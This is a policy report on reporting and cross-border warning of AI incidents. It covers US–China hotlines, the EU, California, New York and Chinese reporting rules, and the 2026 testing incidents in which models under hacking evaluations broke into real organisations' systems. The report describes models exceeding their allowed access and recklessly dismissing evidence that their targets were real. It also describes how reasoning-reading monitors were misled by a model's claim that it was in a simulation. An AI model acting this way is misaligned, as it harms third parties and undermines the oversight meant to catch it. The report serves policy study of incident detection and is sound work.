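### Unanswered hotlines between Washington and Beijing

Exercises assume that the person at the other end wants to answer. Two crises between the United States and China show that this assumption can fail. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States called the bombing a mistake. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI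 Incidents* that American officials called the Beijing–Washington hotline after both events and nobody answered.

The US and Chinese defence ministries have a separate line, but they have to arrange calls 48 hours in advance. Karson and Koh write that China did not use it when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or in 2023 after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. China never formally suspended the line. After Pelosi's visit it cancelled other military talks in protest, and leaving the line unused was part of that protest.

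Karson and Koh, who work on AI policy, propose a voluntary channel for AI incidents that civilian agencies on both sides would use regularly. Routine messages would let each side find phone numbers that no longer work, agree on what terms mean and learn which engineer to ask about a stolen model or a malfunctioning agent. An office that hears from its counterpart every week would also have less reason to read a threat into the next call.

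The United States and Russia have routinely exchanged notifications about missiles and inspections through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers since 1988, including more than 25,000 under the New START treaty. The exchanges continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending the notifications it required, but said it would still give notice of certain missile launches under an older agreement. Routine use seems to have preserved part of the channel, though Russia also had its own reasons to avoid a launch being mistaken for an attack.

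Practice can't make a government answer when it has decided not to. One common explanation for the silences of 1999 and 2001 is that Chinese officials would not speak until their leaders had agreed on a position. If so, a technical channel might work better than a leaders' hotline, because an engineer can report facts about a malfunction without saying who is to blame. But the same political quarrels could still close the AI incident line that US officials said they were planning in September 2026 (discussed in *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

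The sender can make a warning more likely to reach someone who can act by putting it in writing and sending it to several offices at once. A phone call fails if nobody picks up, but officials can read and act on a written warning even while their government refuses to reply.

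## Which rules and channels exist for AI incidents?

The European Union, California and China already require some companies to report serious AI or cybersecurity incidents to a public authority. New York's rules will take effect in January 2027. An authority that receives a report seldom has to warn anyone abroad. In autumn 2026, governments began discussing how to warn one another, but no international alert channel for AI had opened by the end of November.

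### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products, in the country where the incident happened. A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid.

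Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss does not count. In the OECD's terms, providers must report incidents but not hazards.

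The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted or a breach of EU law affects people in several member states.

These deadlines run from awareness of the incident, so a provider can't postpone them by prolonging its investigation, as a government can under the IHR. Providers may submit an incomplete first report. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also tell the provider immediately if they identify a serious incident, which helps because they often see the harm first.

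Regulators have some power to check what providers report. A provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause of an incident. Regulators can also demand technical documentation and, under certain conditions, source code, whereas WHO has no comparable right to a hospital's records.

The duty to report incidents under Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and toys. The reporting duty will have little practical effect before those dates.

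### The EU's rules for frontier models

Under a separate duty in Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

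Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

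Companies that sign must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Like the Early Notification Convention, the code separates a short first message from the fuller account that follows.

Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta still has to obey Article 55, but has not promised to meet the code's deadlines.

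### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
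- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, and it excludes deception that a developer deliberately provokes in a test.

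The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and speak up. From 2027 the emergency office must also publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year, which will give others a limited way to learn from them.

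New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state rewrote the act to follow California's law closely, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

### China's reporting deadlines

China's shortest reporting deadlines come from cybersecurity law. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, cover attacks, software defects and equipment failures that harm networks, data or services. An AI failure must be reported under these measures only if it causes such harm and passes a severity threshold, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

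In China, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident, central government bodies have two, and most other operators have four. A provincial regulator must report a major incident to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within another hour. Operators that don't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first. They must submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

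China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require companies to report illegal content their systems produce and illegal uses they discover. The rules set no deadline in hours and deal with content and misuse more than accidents.

| Rule | Who reports to whom? | Deadline for the first report | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to a national regulator | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
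| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 August 2025 (the duty in Article 55) |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk to life | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
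| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators to their regulator, and in some cases the police | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator | 1 November 2025 |

China's deadlines suggest that a company can report within hours if its first message is allowed to be short. But fast reporting inside a country doesn't guarantee that other countries will be warned. In December 2019, district officials in Wuhan heard of the outbreak four days before WHO found out about it on the internet.

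### A theft in March 2027

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a Californian company discovers that someone has copied the weights of its frontier model, though nobody has been hurt yet. The company also does business in New York and Europe and has signed the EU's code.

The company must tell the AI Office in Brussels by Saturday 6 March. It does not have to report the theft to California, because under SB 53 a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it results in death or injury. New York has a similar definition and will probably read it the same way, in which case the company does not have to report there either.

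Now suppose the company learns on 11 March that the thieves have used the model to shut down a hospital's computers in Brazil, and that a patient has died. It must report to New York by 14 March and to California by 26 March. None of these rules clearly requires anyone to tell Brazil.

### Who has to warn other countries?

The EU's rules go furthest, but they apply mostly within its own borders. A national regulator that receives a report under Article 73 must immediately notify the Commission, even if the regulator has taken no action. If a regulator restricts a product and thinks the effects reach beyond its country, it must also use the EU's alert system for dangerous products, which informs the other member states. This resembles the IHR, with the Commission in WHO's place.

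EU authorities may share information about AI incidents with countries outside the EU, but they have no duty to. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if an agreement protects its confidentiality. The article's secrecy rules don't affect the authorities' right to spread warnings across borders, so the AI Office could warn Brazil about a stolen model.

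California's SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't list foreign governments. American states don't normally conduct foreign policy, so a warning to another country would have to come from the federal government, which SB 53 doesn't require the state to inform. New York's law doesn't require the state to warn other countries either.

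China's measures describe a chain of reports that ends with the national authorities. They don't require Beijing to tell anyone else.

The Early Notification Convention requires governments to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and leaves each government to get the facts from its own plants. For AI, governments have started by requiring companies to report incidents to domestic authorities. This is a useful foundation, because a government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about.

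### The OECD's learning channels

The OECD runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news from around the world for articles about harm or possible harm from AI, and groups those about the same event. WHO's software searches for outbreaks in much the same way, but WHO's analysts then ask governments whether a report is true. The OECD's monitor has no such step, and it doesn't alert anyone.

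The monitor covers only incidents that journalists have reported. It misses a failure inside a laboratory unless the company or an employee reveals it. Trends are also hard to interpret, because a rise in recorded incidents may partly reflect greater press interest in AI.

Researchers can't easily combine databases of AI incidents, because the databases describe the same event in different ways. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 to address this problem. It lists 29 pieces of information that a report can include, such as the kind of harm, its severity, who suffered it and what the AI system was doing. Only seven are mandatory, which keeps a basic report short.

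The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline. It is a form for a learning channel, but an alert channel could use its categories so that regulators in different countries mean the same thing by "serious".

### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

Governments announced four initiatives on AI incidents between September and November 2026. None had a published deadline, a named contact point or a procedure for checking reports.

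| Initiative | Status | What it would cover | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Political statement | "Serious safety incidents", not defined | Neither was among the original signatories |
| US–China incident channel, 25 September | Agreed, with no start date | AI incidents, not defined | Both agreed to it |
| Singapore's reporting pilot, 28 October | Proposed | Serious failures and near misses, in categories still to be agreed | Open to interested countries |
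| Paris Call, 9 November | Signed declaration | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and warning signs of serious harm | Neither signed |

The first of these, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared just before the leaders' week at the UN General Assembly. It lists 22 leaders and ministers, who represented 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders and ministers wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

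One clause of the call covers incident reporting. It urges governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", but does not specify who would share reports with whom. The leaders also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Such a body might one day fill the IAEA's role in an alert system, but the signatories committed only to exploring the idea.

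### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US–China agreement involves fewer countries but matters more, because most of the leading AI developers are in one of the two. Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). This criterion is the closest thing to a notification trigger in the public record, but it is very broad, and each government would presumably judge for itself what threatens the other's security.

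On 25 September, the White House announced in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that the United States and China had created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

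China also reported the dialogue and the channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them as the seventh of eight results and calls the technology AI throughout. The White House had reported that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but Xinhua's list does not mention this agreement. The difference is minor, but in 2010 Chilean officials misread a tsunami alert partly because two agencies used different terms.

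The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua reports this separately from the AI channel, so different offices may handle the memorandum and the channel.

The details of the channel were still open after the summit. On 3 October, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, described a notification system that the United States had yet to propose. At a gala in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the talks, spoke of a planned channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

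The US Treasury released Bessent's remarks the next day. They included no start date or explanation of how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Bessent said the channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models, and that the governments also planned to exchange methods for testing models before release. By that description, Beijing would report an incident in Texas caused by a Chinese model. It is less clear who would report an incident involving a published model that someone in a third country had modified.

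Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. His reported remarks don't mention the incident channel. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The article reports nothing from him about the channel either.

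Two months after the agreement, neither government had publicly named an office to answer calls. Naming one is a basic requirement, given that Chinese officials left the existing hotline unanswered in 1999 and 2001. The lack of an announcement doesn't mean that either side has dropped the idea, and the two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Even a working channel would leave out most countries. Two governments can keep a bilateral line confidential, which may make them franker, but nothing in the agreement provides for passing warnings to other countries. The United States may also resist adding countries to the channel. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

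### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting for the 22 countries that had by then joined the September call, and the European Commission, which had also joined. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries start a pilot for sharing reports on AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), the countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange it, and find out what works before considering a wider scheme.

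Wong took civil aviation's study of near misses as his model. He noted that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures. Many of these failures cause no harm, so existing laws may not require anyone to report them. The EU's Article 73 and California's SB 53 support his point, because their definitions exclude most near misses.

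The pilot would therefore be mainly a learning channel. Wong gave no deadline for reports, and joining would not commit a country to urgent alerts at any hour. This limited commitment is probably an advantage at this stage, because countries can test a shared form on old cases with little effort, and the officials who do so will get to know their counterparts abroad.

Its weakness is that participation is voluntary. The countries most willing to join may not be the ones where incidents begin, and neither the United States nor China had signed the original call. Reports from users could partly fill this gap, because a Singaporean bank can describe how an American model failed without waiting for an American report. Wong also suggested that small groups of countries lead the work and build on existing efforts. The OECD's framework is an obvious place to start.

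### The Paris Call and its critics

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November. The Élysée published their declaration as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands also published the full text, as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This version lists nine countries as signatories, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

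This is the only one of the four initiatives that companies signed. Its third commitment concerns "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories describe rapid alert systems as "essential" and want them to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity.

The next paragraph is much weaker. The signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They have not agreed to create a new alert system, or even that they need one.

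The text is more promising in the range of events it covers. These are serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last category would include a theft of model weights that had hurt nobody, which SB 53 does not cover. The text also envisages reports between companies and governments, between governments, and directly between companies. Direct reports between companies could be the fastest when one developer discovers an attack that would also work on its competitors' models.

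Policymakers make a firmer promise on reporting when they "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers, who should be able to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. If governments keep this promise, an engineer could warn the authorities even if their employer wanted to stay silent.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised it for lacking enforcement power. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc's count of six countries and ten companies differs from the Dutch list, perhaps because governments were still joining.

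CeSIA is right about incident reporting. The Paris Call sets no deadline for companies that sign it to report a serious incident, and no penalty for hiding one. Voluntary cooperation suits tsunami warnings because governments gain little by hiding an earthquake, but an AI company may gain a great deal by hiding a theft.

The declaration may still be useful alongside the laws. Anthropic and OpenAI must already by law report to California and Brussels by set deadlines. The missing step is for those authorities to pass reports on to other governments, and a declaration signed by governments and companies gives officials a reason to start negotiating this.

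## Can AI incidents be detected and checked the same way?

The methods for detecting and checking other disasters only partly work for AI incidents. Other countries can record an earthquake or a radioactive cloud with their own instruments, but they have no comparable way to detect a model misbehaving inside a company's computers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during tests, and the developers did not find out for months. But once somebody looks, they can find a fuller record of an AI incident than of an outbreak or a reactor accident.

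### The break-ins of 2026

All three developers used Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking ability before release. The models' task was to break into the computers of a fictional company. They were not supposed to reach the internet, but a mistake in the set-up left a connection open, and in a few runs models entered the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the three incidents to April. Anthropic started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found all three by the next day. In September it added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed.

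Irregular told the other developers in late July. Meta confirmed one break-in on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed three on 18 September (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, which contradicts Anthropic's dates, so the date of Meta's incident is uncertain.

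| Developer and incidents | When they happened | Who noticed, and when | When victims heard | When governments heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | The earliest in April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | From 27 July | Not disclosed | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September, exact date not disclosed | Not disclosed | 9 September |
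| Meta, one | Not disclosed by Meta; May according to Constantin | Irregular told Meta in late July; Meta has not disclosed when it first noticed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August |
| Google, three | May | Irregular told Google in late July | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 18 September |

The column on governments has the fewest entries. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta on 7 August to ask when it had detected the break-in, when it had told the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency. Companies may have informed governments in confidence. It's unclear whether the reporting laws required them to, since nobody was hurt and it's debatable whether the intrusions did serious harm to property.

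Anthropic took three to four months to notice its earliest April incident and six days to publish it. It did not notice the January incident for at least six months. By comparison, the median outbreak in Kluberg and colleagues' data took 20 days to discover. A stricter reporting deadline would not have helped Anthropic notice the incidents sooner, because the deadline would start only once the company was aware of them.

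Google, by contrast, knew about its incidents for about seven weeks before it said anything in public, and it spoke only after The Wall Street Journal had the story. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company felt the events did not require public disclosure. This view has some merit. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026), Google says that the model stopped each time it identified a target as real, that it did no damage, and that the victims had been informed. Anthropic had also described the underlying fault in July, so other developers could already check for it. But during those seven weeks, any government trying to judge the size of the problem would have left three incidents and one of the largest developers out of its count.

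### One disclosure led to the next

The first report came from a victim, Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) notes that Hugging Face announced a security incident about a week before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic told Irregular, which checked its logs and told its other customers. Within about two weeks, Hugging Face's report had led to the discovery of unrelated break-ins.

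This result depended on OpenAI publishing and Anthropic deciding to look, not on any treaty or alert channel. If OpenAI had taken Google's view of what needs disclosing, the other break-ins might still be unknown.

Irregular's position was valuable because it alone could see that several developers had the same fault. But it was also compromised, because a testing firm that depends on AI companies for its income can hardly announce their failures before they do. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their own processes. The report was online by mid-August, a month before Google confirmed anything, so readers had no way to know that a fourth developer was involved.

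The published accounts don't establish how many victims there were. According to Irregular, a fictional company in one test happened to share its name with a real website, and models from several developers targeted that site. Adding up the developers' totals might therefore count the same victim more than once. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations, and Google and Meta haven't named theirs either. They may have good reasons, since naming a company with weak security invites further attacks, but outsiders can't check the count without the names.

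### Why nobody noticed for months

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, said she was "taken aback by how long it took" the developers to detect the behaviour, and that they should have watched the tests as they ran (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring would have helped.

Irregular offers a partial defence. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Hacking tests also call for attacks, so their logs are full of them and an ordinary security alarm would go off constantly.

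Rare incidents are hard to detect without many false alarms. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. An alarm that caught all six but also flagged 0.1% of the harmless runs would produce about 141 false alarms, so only 4% of its warnings would be real. A team could still read 147 logs, but the six runs that led to break-ins each contained between 10 and 34 hours of work.

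WHO's news search has the same problem, and Anthropic also filters in stages. After the fourth incident turned up, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Unlike a sea-level gauge, an AI reviewer can be misled by the model it is reviewing. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, those that read a model's written reasoning missed the most worrying incident. In that run, the model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

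Anthropic changed its own judgment for a similar reason. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on a model's stated beliefs. Constantin treats the one badly configured test environment as a problem of managing suppliers, which is right about how the models got online but doesn't explain what they did there.

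The September revision is to Anthropic's credit, because few companies correct themselves in public at such length. It also shows that a prompt, honest first report on an AI incident can still be wrong, as Japan's first estimate of the 2011 earthquake was.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Detecting an event is only half the task, because somebody then has to decide whether other countries need to know. Gomez and colleagues wrote a set of criteria for that decision. An official works through them in order:

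1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does the law exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and is that harm at least level 4 (severe) on a five-level scale?
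6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An event ends up in one of three categories. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents. For each, they asked whether the framework would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

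| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with AI | Escalate | Met the conditions for immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked campaigns that crossed borders and were hard to undo |
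| False stories planted where AI developers would collect them as training data | Escalate | As for the influence campaigns |
| Exposed database at a platform for AI agents | Alert | A near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Short of a full loss of control |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |
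| AI used to choose military targets | Discard | Military use is excluded |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not contribute to the attack |

Five incidents were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked best for events with a clear beginning, severe harm and an obvious role for AI.

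The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the questions. An event must pass the causation test before officials ask about weapons, so they would drop a suspected poison plot because they did not yet know whether a chatbot had helped. Under the IHR, by contrast, an unknown cause is a reason to notify. Gomez and colleagues allow for different levels of confidence about causation, but the ricin case was still dropped.

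### Four faults in the existing rules

The test led Gomez and colleagues to four faults in current reporting rules, mainly the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

Most of the rules require a report only after someone has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues think earlier escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. The theft of an AI model's weights meets all three conditions.

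**Assessing incidents one at a time can miss their combined harm.** Millions of deepfakes may cause severe harm even if each causes only moderate harm, yet SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. The EU requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. The Irregular cases show why combining incidents matters for AI, since each developer saw only its own few break-ins.

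**Some thresholds are hard to measure, and others miss real harm.** Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Before a developer could monitor for that, someone would have to list every relevant law, decide what breaks it and work out how a breach would appear in the developer's data. SB 53's numerical definition of catastrophic risk is easy to apply but excludes a breach that causes real distress to 10,000 people. The EU's rules for financial firms are a workable compromise, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or effects in two member states.

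A warning system can go wrong by treating a lasting condition as an event. According to OpenAI figures cited in the paper, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The problem has no start date or end, so a rule that responds to the presence of harm would sound the alarm either every week or never.

Gomez and colleagues propose handling lasting conditions as banks handle fraud, by measuring the normal rate and escalating if it exceeds an agreed limit. In a service with 700 million weekly users, a rate of 0.07% means 490,000 people. If regulators set the limit at 0.09%, they would hear about the problem when the number passed 630,000. This method requires developers to measure the same thing in the same way, which they don't yet do. It also accepts the existing level of harm as normal, a choice many people would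 dispute.

The researchers think the four faults have a common origin. A trigger works only as well as the definitions it uses, and those definitions are useless without data. A government that writes the triggers first may produce a law that looks complete but can't be applied.

### How far to trust the test

The study's weakest point is that the same people designed the criteria, chose the incidents and applied the criteria to them. They acknowledge that ten cases can't represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might reach different conclusions. The second concern seems justified, because officials from 142 countries disagreed widely when they applied Annex 2 of the IHR to the same invented events, and its four questions are simpler than these eight.

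The study also has no independent standard for the right answer, while Haustein and colleagues at least had seven outside experts. In this study, "escalate" counts as a success mostly because the researchers thought the incident deserved it. Two of the five escalations are also less certain than they appear in the table. On the detailed severity scale, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several, but the scale has no way to combine ratings across categories. They were escalated only after an overall judgment about the whole group.

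Testing the criteria on ten well-known incidents also cannot show how many false alarms they would cause. To find out, someone would have to apply the criteria to a few hundred ordinary events, including many that no country needs to hear about. The study is better evidence about gaps in the existing laws, which anyone can check by reading those laws, than about the replacement it proposes.

The eight criteria do produce a sensible result for the Irregular incidents, which happened too late for the study to include. AI caused the break-ins, which shared a root cause and revealed a weakness that affected several developers, so they would justify at least an alert. Whether they also count as a loss of control is debatable, because the developers could have stopped their models at any moment but didn't know they needed to.

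### Can news reports replace mandatory ones?

Public databases of AI incidents, most of them built from news stories, are the nearest equivalent to WHO's search for outbreaks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) argues that the incident counts in these databases are useful only when combined with information about how widely people use a system, people's incentives to report its failures, and experts' assessments of the cases. It makes this argument through studies of autonomous vehicles and deepfakes.

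Incident counts can mislead without data on how widely people use a system. Suppose a city records 20 crashes of self-driving cars in one year and 40 in the next. If the cars drove 1 million km in the first year and 4 million in the second, the crash rate fell from 20 to 10 per million km, even though newspaper readers would have seen the number of crashes double.

Newspapers can also miss crashes altogether. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report collisions, so its records can include ones that no journalist covered. Failures inside a developer's own systems are much easier to miss than crashes, which happen on public streets in front of witnesses. Press coverage is therefore a poor substitute for mandatory reports of these internal failures.

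The OECD's monitor, which gathers news about AI incidents, illustrates the difficulty because it lists one event twice, with conflicting accounts of the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that a break-in by a Meta model did no damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says that the same break-in altered another company's systems and harmed property. Software wrote both summaries from news stories.

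### Who else could provide evidence?

Victims are the most obvious independent source. Hugging Face, for example, reported its breach before OpenAI did. But of the three victims in Anthropic's July report, the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Victims also see only the effects of an incident. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model put harmful software on PyPI, a public library of code, and PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone at PyPI knew an AI model was responsible until Anthropic told them.

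A national cyber response team collects reports of attacks and warns other likely targets, so it can compare such fragments. If a bank and a hospital report similar break-ins on the same day, the team may spot the connection before either victim does. Many teams already exchange technical warnings with counterparts abroad. These teams are probably the best existing source of information on attacks that use AI, but they depend on victims noticing the attacks, and they examine the damaged computers rather than the AI model.

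Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, may notice if someone is running a stolen model. Running a frontier model for many users takes a large number of advanced chips, and renting them leaves payment and usage records. But a provider normally can't see what a customer is computing, and a thief with their own chips doesn't need to rent any. Some providers, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, so they aren't independent and might have to report a rival or a partner.

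Outside evaluators have much closer access to the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. A government evaluator has more freedom than Irregular had because it doesn't need a developer's business, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

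Anthropic has also invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. WHO's scientists in Wuhan had far less access. But METR's investigation, like WHO's, depends on the consent of the party being investigated, and Anthropic and METR must both agree to any extension.

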